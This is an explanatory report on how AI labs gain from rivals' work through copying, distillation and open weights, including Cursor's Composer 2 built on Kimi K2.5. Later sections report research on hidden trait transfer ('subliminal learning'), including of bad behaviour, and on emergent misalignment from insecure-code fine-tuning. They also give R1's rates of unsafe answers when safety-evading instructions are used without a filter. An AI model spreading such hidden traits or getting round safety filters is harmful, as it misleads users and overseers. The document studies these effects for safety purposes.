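Labs learn a good deal from each other without sharing weights, because researchers read each other's papers, talk and change jobs. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for another lab to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. The team's version scored 80.3% on a standard measure, against 90.2% for the original, and probably used about half the compute. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

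Lambert thinks Chinese labs save compute by publishing very detailed technical reports and deliberately sharing what they have learned. When one lab has shown that an idea works, the others can use less compute to test it, avoiding what he calls "double-spending research compute". Since experiments take most of a lab's compute, he expects this to keep the Chinese labs going for longer than outsiders assume. American closed labs can read the same reports, but he thinks they gain less because they are usually some months ahead.

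Lambert was partly answering a reader who asked whether Chinese labs might save money by settling on one base model. He thinks they wouldn't, because a lab that wants the best model has to fit its hardware, data and software together while all three are changing quickly. For the same reason, companies tend to turn open tools into private versions, which improve faster than the public ones. He says nobody has published a full recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models.

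Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Even if those two companies understood a new method on the day of its release, they would need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leaders would keep improving their own models. The leaders can also copy from them, especially when their models are open, and researchers change jobs in both directions. Epoch AI cites a study of other industries in which a 10% increase in R&D by firms with similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2% to 3%. It admits that the comparison is not direct, but the effect is far too small to suggest that copying could close a tenfold gap.

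The spending shares in the previous section provide another test of this. If the leader puts a tenth of its compute into final training runs, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute budget can match the size of those runs only by doing no experiments. MiniMax and Z.AI still use most of their compute for experiments.

Lambert could still be right about the savings. A lab that learns from a rival's report may use the compute it saves for other experiments, so the share of its compute spent on development would stay the same even though it got more research done. Copying can save all the Chinese labs money even if they remain well behind OpenAI.

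Some advantages do not spread easily between labs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that serving customers gives companies data that competitors cannot buy. It also argues that a model trained to imitate another's answers does not learn to recover from its own mistakes, a skill that matters most in long tasks. Shared weights would give other labs the trained behaviour, but not the customer data.

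### Would sharing slow AI development or speed it up?

If labs shared a model, they would probably spend the savings on something else, though they might spend less in total and development might slow down. In the five-lab example from the previous section, the labs saved $11 billion a year when four of them used the first lab's model and dropped half of their own development work. Adding a year's savings to the $0.5 billion budget for the first lab's final training run would pay for a run 23 times as large.

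The chip shortage also makes it unlikely that saved compute would sit idle. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a March 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that the limit on AI's growth was the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. While the shortage lasts, other buyers will want any chips a lab gives up.

Researchers who previously had no good model to work with may also contribute more. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) found a significant increase in research activity among language-model specialists after Meta released LLaMA. Interest was already growing quickly after ChatGPT, so LLaMA may not explain the whole increase. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier labs to publish a small version of each new model, and argues that this would speed up both safety research and commercial development.

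Sharing a base model doesn't stop developers from racing either. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) studied 66,935 models adapted from 805 base models on Hugging Face. Adapted models received fewer likes if they came out later, or in the same week as many others from the same base. A 100-day delay was associated with roughly 10% fewer likes after adjusting for downloads, which rewards developers who hurry. But later models had less time to collect likes, so the true penalty for waiting may be smaller. Likes measure popularity, so they can't show whether the rushed models were worse.

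On the other side, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that inventors invest too little because others can copy their ideas, leaving them with only part of the benefit. If every lab could use the best model for free, each would have less reason to pay for the next one. Development would then slow, perhaps after a fast start while everyone used up existing ideas. Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe, however, that leading labs have to reinvest whatever they earn to stay ahead of rivals. A close competitor may therefore make a leader spend more, at least while investors still expect a large reward.

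*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal analysis of part of this problem. In it, a developer chooses a licence fee and how much to publish, a second company adapts the model for users, and a rival developer arrives later. Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, but also makes it easier for the second company to switch to the rival. If that company learns a lot from working with one model, the first developer may charge a low fee to keep it as a customer. A rule that requires full openness can make it impossible to keep the customer, so the developer raises its fee before the rival arrives. The second company may then adapt the model less than it did before the rule. The paper calls this an "openness trap", which can disappear if the company's experience is equally useful with other models.

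Their model takes the quality of the base model as given. So does *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), in which a developer gives up revenue in return for indirect benefits such as a better reputation. Neither can show whether labs would train the next frontier model sooner.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Both race when the risk is low, but when it is high they can hold back without any agreement, because each would lose too much in a disaster. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, and hidden progress makes it harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before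 its rival responds.

Neither firm can copy the other in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it gives some idea of what sharing would do. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. If the rival received every advance immediately, the firm would gain less by moving first, so it would have less reason to race. It would still gain something from advancing, because both firms earn more when they advance together. If labs published weights only after months of internal use, most of the reduction in racing would be lost, since they could still build up a lead in secret.

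On balance, sharing would probably speed up development as long as chips are scarce and investors keep paying. The argument for a slowdown depends on labs cutting their budgets once they can no longer keep the results to themselves.

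## How does distillation work, and how much compute does it save?

In distillation, one model (the teacher) produces training material for another (the student), which is usually smaller. A lab can use a rival's model as the teacher even if it cannot download the weights, by training on the model's outputs. The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill with a small fraction of the compute used to develop that skill, but the fraction is much larger when the student's own pretraining is included.

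### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observed that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than it gives "carrot". An ordinary training label contains only the correct answer, so a student model would need many examples to learn such similarities. The student can learn them faster from the teacher model's full list of probabilities, which the paper calls soft targets.

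A model first computes a score for each possible answer and then converts the scores to probabilities:

probability of an answer = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all answers

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose a teacher gives three possible next words the scores 4, 2 and 0.

| Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
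| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

At a temperature of 1, the third word has almost no influence on training. Raising the temperature to 2 makes the less likely words count for more. The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = T² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities, *q*, are from the teacher's, *p*. It is the sum of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*) over all the answers, and it is zero when *q* and *p* match. At T = 2, a student that gives each of the three words a probability of one third has a divergence of 0.266 and a loss of 4 × 0.266, or 1.06.

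Raising the temperature weakens the training signal from the teacher by a factor of roughly T², and multiplying by T² corrects for this. Hinton and colleagues got the best results by also training the student on the correct answers, and the correction keeps the balance between the two signals steady when the temperature changes. After training, the student's temperature is set back to 1.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network, the student, made 146 after ordinary training but only 74 after distillation. In another experiment, the images used for distillation included no 3s. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after an adjustment to a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from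 the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

### Training on the teacher's text

For a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the teacher produces a list of probabilities for them at every position in a text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the lists for 4 billion tokens of text would fill 1.2 petabytes. Developers can reduce the storage needed by keeping only the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

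A simpler method is to have the teacher write answers and fine-tune the student on them like any other text. In the example above, the teacher would choose the first word about 87 times in 100. A student that saw enough samples would learn the same probabilities, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) points out. Distillation originally meant only training on the probabilities, as Epoch AI notes, but people now commonly use the word for both methods.

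Distillation can happen by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, mentions that the web pages used to pretrain the base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text deliberately, but the base model may have learned from it.

### Grading the student's own text

A student that trains only on the teacher's text gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which can build up over a long answer. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions that beginners get into. Reinforcement learning is more like playing many games without a coach, since the player finds out who won but not which moves mattered.

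On-policy distillation combines the two. The training goes as follows:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher processes that answer and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token.
3. Each token receives a score, log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

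If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is log(0.1), or about −2.3. The score averaged over the student's choices is the negative of the reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), which is the same divergence as before with the two models swapped.

Thinking Machines shows the scores for a student model's response to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic and overlooked that ice melts. The words that began the wrong line of reasoning received large penalties, but the wrong final answer did not, because it followed from that reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have penalised every word of the response equally.

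The best-known measurement of the saving comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on text from stronger models and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. From that starting point, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher model.

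The report also argues that distillation expands the range of problems the student can solve. On AIME 2024, the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% after distillation but stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning. The test has only 30 problems, though, so the increase is one problem.

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with a similar student and measured the compute needed to raise its score from 60% to 70%. On-policy distillation took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the compute used by the teacher. Fine-tuning on more of the teacher's text would have taken 9 times as much, or 30 times as much if the teacher also had to generate that text. These multiples are uncertain because Thinking Machines extrapolated the compute for the extra fine-tuning from a smaller run.

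Developers often use both methods, starting with the teacher's text. Alibaba did this for the small models in its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers models that also process images. The first stage gives the student basic reasoning skills. Without them, its own answers would be too poor to be worth grading. In a comment on *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), one of the researchers wrote that the student stopped improving after about 120 steps of on-policy distillation alone, and that starting with the teacher's text led to a higher final score. Each on-policy example also takes far more compute than an example of ready-made text, because the student has to write it first.

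Distillation can also shorten a model's answers, which reduces the compute needed to run it. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on a software framework for post-training, reports that on-policy distillation can more than halve the length of a student's answers without a reliable change in accuracy.

### What the student's developer needs

| Method | What the teacher must supply | Is a text-only service enough? |
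|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary, or the most likely part of it, at every position | No |
| Training on generated text | Text | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | The probability of each token that the student wrote | No |

Anyone who has the teacher's weights can use all three methods. The provider of a closed model could return the probabilities too, but if it returns only text, outsiders can use only the second of the three. They can also use the teacher to grade the student's finished answers and treat the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning, though this loses the guidance on individual tokens.

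The most common version of on-policy distillation needs only one number from the teacher for each token. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) explains that this avoids moving and storing full lists of probabilities, and that several recent open models use it. The method is harder to apply when the two models divide text into different tokens, a problem that *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) tries to solve. An open-weight teacher is therefore most useful to developers whose models come from the same family.

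### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained the DeepSeek-R1 students on text alone, fine-tuning six models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 804,745 examples. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. About 600,000 of them were worked solutions to reasoning problems, and DeepSeek kept only solutions that reached the right answer. The students went through the examples two or three times and had no reinforcement learning afterwards.

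| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (not distilled from R1) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

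MATH-500 is another set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions. The smallest student beat GPT-4o, then a leading general model, on both mathematics tests but was well behind it in science.

To test whether the teacher was necessary, DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without R1's solutions. It reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the student trained on those solutions. At this size, distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning. The student's base model also mattered, since the Llama student did no better on AIME than a Qwen student a fifth of its size.

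### How much compute did the students save?

By the rule from the first section, one pass through 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 5,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning made two or three passes through the full 4.3 billion tokens, the ratio falls to around 2,000. Both ratios leave out nearly all of the student's training, because Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen model before DeepSeek fine-tuned it. Alibaba has said that it used up to 18 trillion tokens for the Qwen2.5 series, which includes this model.

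| Work | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining R1's base model (37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| All of R1's training, by Epoch AI's estimate | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing 4.3 billion tokens with the teacher, not counting rejected answers | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Pretraining that student, if it saw all 18 trillion tokens | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |

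The student took almost as much compute as its teacher when pretraining is included, because distillation replaced only the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model.

Distillation still saved a lot of compute on this part of the work. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours to turn its base model into R1, including 5,000 to create the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student would have taken about 2,000 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation. Adding the 5,000 hours for the examples brings the student's total to about a twentieth of the teacher's, and the other five students could reuse the examples.

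Post-training, including experiments, took 21% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3. Another lab that divided its compute the same way and used distillation to avoid post-training entirely would save about a fifth of its compute. The saving could be larger at frontier labs, which probably spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning.

A lab can save more compute by distilling into a smaller model, but the smaller model is less capable. Pretraining the 14-billion-parameter student on 18 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of R1's total. The student scored 10 percentage points below R1 on AIME and 12 below on GPQA Diamond.

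### Distillation during pretraining

A developer can also use a teacher during pretraining, by training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when this is worthwhile. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results:

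student's loss = *L* + *G* × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in real text. *L* is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so its loss moves closer to the teacher's. *G* describes how hard the teacher is to imitate:

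*G* = *L*^(−c₀) × [1 + (*L* ÷ (d₁ × *M*))^(1 ÷ f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁)

*M* is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that Busbridge and colleagues estimated from their experiments. The formula predicted students' losses to within about 1%.

When the teacher improves, *L* falls but *G* rises. At first the student benefits, but beyond a certain point a better teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A developer with a small student may therefore do better with a moderately good teacher than with the best one. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so a large and a small teacher with the same loss produce equally good students.

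Using the simple rule for training compute, the total cost of distillation is roughly

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × (teacher's parameters) × D + 6 × (teacher's parameters) × (teacher's training tokens)

The first term is for training the student, the second for running the teacher on the student's training text, and the third for training the teacher. If the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student, running it takes more compute than training the student. For example, running a 70-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, while training an 8-billion-parameter student on them would take about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. A developer who stores the teacher's probabilities can reuse them to train several students without running the teacher again.

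Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary pretraining only if the student's training budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. The teacher must also already exist or have another use, such as serving customers or training more students. When the budget had to cover training a new teacher for a single student, ordinary pretraining always gave a better result.

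Distillation therefore saves compute only when someone else has already trained the teacher or when many students use the same one. Any number of labs can use a published model as a teacher, so its value extends beyond its direct users. These experiments used English web text and models far below frontier size, and they measured predictions rather than reasoning. They are better evidence for the general pattern than for how much a frontier lab would save.

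### Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving

In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively estimated that training on a stronger model's outputs lets a lab reach similar ability across many tasks with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

Part of the evidence came from the R1 students, which matched models with several times more pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and at least a hundred times more on MATH-500. (Epoch AI wrote that these students had trained on R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on text.) Epoch AI distrusted such large differences between tests and looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so six is an upper limit on the factor saved by distillation. Judging by its speed,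 OpenAI's GPT-5-mini may have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

The estimate is plausible, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Savings in tokens and savings in parameters are different quantities, neither converts directly into FLOP, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the size of the GPT-5 models. A fivefold saving would let a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute do as much as if it had half.

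### What students fail to learn

Distillation is limited by the size of the student model. In the R1 table, scores fall quickly in the smallest models, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student with a hundredth of its teacher's parameters kept the same broad range of abilities.

Students also tend to improve most on the kinds of tasks they trained on. Mathematics and code made up 75% of the examples for the R1 students, so their benchmark scores probably overstate how close they came to R1 overall. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. A distilled model can therefore seem better in a short conversation than it is in actual use.

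Distilling from a weaker teacher can make the student worse. SIA-Lab, run by Tsinghua University and ByteDance, distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 into a 7-billion-parameter student that already scored 56.7%. The student's score dropped to about 50%. The student improved when the lab then trained it only on the change that reinforcement learning had made to the small model.

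But a student can outperform its teacher, as some did in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) found the same with two models of equal size on school mathematics problems. Neither result shows that a lab could surpass frontier models through distillation. The R1 paper concludes that going further probably still requires stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

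Student models also need their own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek left it out to show the effect of distillation alone, and expected it to improve the students considerably. Epoch AI, following Lambert, thinks that a lab cannot get strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks without large-scale trial and error by its own model. The lab therefore still has to build the practice environments, such as software projects with automatic tests, and pay to run them. On-policy distillation reduces this work for a lab that has a suitable teacher's weights, so that lab has less of it to do than one with access only to a text service.

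### Hidden transfer of traits

A student can also pick up traits that its developer did not intend to copy. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest, and the student became fond of owls too. The same thing happened with code and written reasoning, and with a teacher that had been made to behave badly.

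The effect appeared when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from different ones. A likely reason is that giving the teacher a trait shifts its weights in a particular direction, which slightly changes everything it writes. Training a student with the same starting weights to imitate that writing shifts its weights in a similar direction. A student with different starting weights would not be expected to change in the same way.

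Later experiments have found the effect in more kinds of text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested eight new fine-tuning tasks and found it in all of them, though unevenly. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and found that teaching one could also strengthen related ones. The paper also cites two studies that found the effect brittle.

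Filtering the text is not a reliable defence. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing of the text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* offers a method that detects and blocks the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task, but it was tested only on preferences for animals. It is unclear how well the method would work on other traits, such as a tendency to deceive users.

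The R1 students had different base models from their teacher, so the original form of subliminal learning should not have affected them much. The risk would be greater if many labs built on the same open base model and trained on each other's outputs. A hidden flaw in one lab's model could spread to the others through text that looked harmless.

### Does safe behaviour carry over?

There is much less evidence about whether a student learns its teacher's refusals. A student mostly learns how the teacher responds to the prompts chosen by the student's developer. If those prompts include dangerous requests and the developer keeps the refusals in the training data, the student should learn to refuse. A student trained only on answers to mathematics problems gets no examples of refusing.

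The R1 students probably received few such examples. DeepSeek took the reasoning solutions, three quarters of the data, from an early version of R1, before the training stage that rewarded harmless answers. The other quarter came mostly from an earlier model's training set and may have included some refusals. Five of the six students also started from base models, so they had little earlier safety training.

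A student that starts with good safety training can lose some of it when fine-tuned. Thinking Machines found that fine-tuning a finished Qwen model on company documents made it worse at following instructions, and refusals may weaken just as easily. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher might help restore refusals, but only if the developer includes prompts that call for them.

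Distillation doesn't copy the filters that run on the provider's servers. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions without the company's filter and 8.5% with it. When the questions came with instructions designed to get round the model's safety training, the figures were 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it. A student that imitated R1 perfectly would behave like the model without the filter.

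## What do others gain from a model they can download?

A company that has a model's weights does not need to distil it, because it can continue the training where the developer stopped. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, started from the weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to build Composer 2, a programming model it launched in March 2026.

Cursor was paying for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold competing programming tools. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor had more than a million daily users and was losing money on individual subscriptions. Having its own model would make Cursor less dependent on its rivals' prices.

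### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Composer 2. To choose a base model, it tested how well candidates knew programming, predicted Cursor's own code and kept track of changing information, and considered how efficiently they would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. American companies offered few open-weight models of that size at the time. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token.

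The first stage was continued pretraining, in which the model kept learning to predict the next token, but mostly on code. Cursor used most of the compute on passages of 32,000 tokens, then moved to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle large projects, and finished with a little fine-tuning on programming tasks. Cursor tested whether this stage was useful by giving a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code after continued pretraining, the more reward it earned in reinforcement learning.

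The second stage was reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools customers have. The model attempted each programming problem several times, and each attempt earned a reward based on whether the code worked, how concise it was and whether it followed good practice.

Long tasks produce more text than the model can read at once, so it also learned to summarise its own work and continue from the summary. The reward for the whole task applied to the summaries too, which discouraged bad ones. Cursor also subtracted a penalty for effort:

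penalty = [(1 + k × x)^(1 − q) − 1] ÷ [k × (1 − q)]

Here x combines measures such as the number of tokens written and tools used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 when x is 3, 4 when x is 8 and 6 when x is 15. Each further bit of effort adds less to the penalty than the one before, so the model learns to answer easy requests quickly but can still work for a long time on hard ones.

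Cursor used reinforcement learning to update all the model's weights. After every step, it sent the changes to Fireworks AI, a hosting company whose servers ran the model's attempts. Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning, but customers can use only the training methods the provider offers.

### A better model for Cursor's own customers

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
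|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

Cursor ran all these tests itself, except the one of Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. The largest improvement over Kimi K2.5 was on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. Its requests are short and vague, and a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the best-known public tests. Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, using its own software, so Composer 2 may have hardly improved on Kimi K2.5 in that test. The additional training seems to have helped much more with the kind of work Cursor's customers do than with programming in general.

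Composer 2 cost $2.50 per million output tokens at launch, compared with $25 for Opus 4.6 and $15 for GPT-5.4. It was also much narrower than either model, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said it would not help people with their taxes or write poems.

Its successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights and kept the same price. Cursor added a form of on-policy distillation in which the model is its own teacher. Cursor inserted a hint where the model had made a mistake. If the model had called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the hint listed the available tools. Cursor then trained the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gave with the hint. On a harder version of CursorBench, the score rose from 52.2% for Composer 2 to 63.2%. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also did well outside Cursor's own test, ranking third on the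 coding agent index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

### How much did the download save?

Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's share at 85%. If both figures count the base model the same way, Cursor's training grew from about 3 times the base model's compute to about 5.7 times.

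By this measure, downloading Kimi K2.5 saved Cursor a quarter of the training compute for Composer 2. The true saving was probably larger, because Cursor also avoided many of the experiments that Moonshot needed before its final runs. Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training took nearly five GPU-hours in total, including experiments, for every GPU-hour of the final runs. If Moonshot's ratio was similar and Cursor would have had to repeat all of that work, downloading the base model saved more compute than Cursor used for its own final training of Composer 2. But Cursor could have skipped some of those experiments anyway by reading published research.

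Cursor intended to rely on Kimi only briefly. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. An open-weight model let Cursor sell a competitive product before it could afford to train a base model, but Cursor still went on to repeat the work of training one.

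### The dispute over credit

Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. Within hours, a developer intercepted Cursor's requests and found that the model's internal name contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Robinson then confirmed where the base model came from, and Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks.

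It was less clear whether Cursor had complied with the licence. Moonshot's licences for Kimi K2 and the later Kimi K3 require large commercial products to display the model's name. Kimi K2.5 also came with a modified MIT licence, and VentureBeat suggested that Cursor might not have met the attribution requirement at first. Moonshot did not say in its statement whether the partnership changed that requirement.

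Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous Composer model, and it quickly did so again. A developer of open weights may therefore find it hard to check whether other companies credit it, particularly if those companies offer their versions only as a service.

### How often do people reuse open models?

Alibaba's Qwen is the most common starting point for new models. In the summer, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives, meaning models made from Qwen, with about 180 to 210 more appearing each day (Constellation Research, 2026). By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Fortune reports that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August. Alibaba presumably counts more kinds of derivative or includes other websites.

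*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models. By March 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times and Meta's Llama models 476 million times. In February, 69% of new derivative models were based on Qwen and 11% on Llama.

The ranking is different when models are compared by use instead of downloads. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to models hosted by many companies. Among the ten open models with the most traffic there in January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed 31% of the tokens and Xiaomi's processed 27%. Qwen's lead in downloads comes largely from small models. In February, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI together.

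Most published models are rarely downloaded. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, cites Hugging Face's summer survey, which found that 1.5% of models received 99.2% of downloads. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion accounted for 1%. These figures include small specialised models, many of which Lambert and Brand leave out.

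Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Automated software tests may download the same small model repeatedly, while a company can download a large model once and serve thousands of people. Lambert and Brand also point out that cloud companies keep their own copies and that some developers use other sites, such as ModelScope. They argue that the broad trends are still reliable because the available measures mostly agree.

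Counts of derivative models can include copies that were merely compressed or converted to another format, and they leave out models whose makers keep the new weights private. Composer 2.5, one of the most widely used descendants of Kimi K2.5, is available only through Cursor, so it appears neither among the derivatives on Hugging Face nor in OpenRouter's figures. The public data could therefore greatly understate commercial reuse.

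### Research that needs the weights

Outside researchers can usually see only a closed model's input and output text. When they can download a model's weights, they can also record its activations, which are the numbers each layer computes while processing a text, and change them to see what happens.

One common method looks for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a behaviour. The researcher runs the model on examples with and without the behaviour and subtracts one average from the other:

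*v* = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it

To suppress the behaviour, the researcher removes the part of each activation *h* that lies along *v*:

new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *u*) × *u*

Here *u* is *v* scaled to length 1. If *h* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), the new *h* is (0, 4). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. If the behaviour disappears and the model otherwise works normally, the direction probably helps cause it.

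Soligo, Turner and colleagues used this method in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Soligo and colleagues produced this effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a direction associated with it. Removing that direction also reduced harmful answers in versions they had fine-tuned on different bad examples, which suggests the versions had gone wrong in a similar way.

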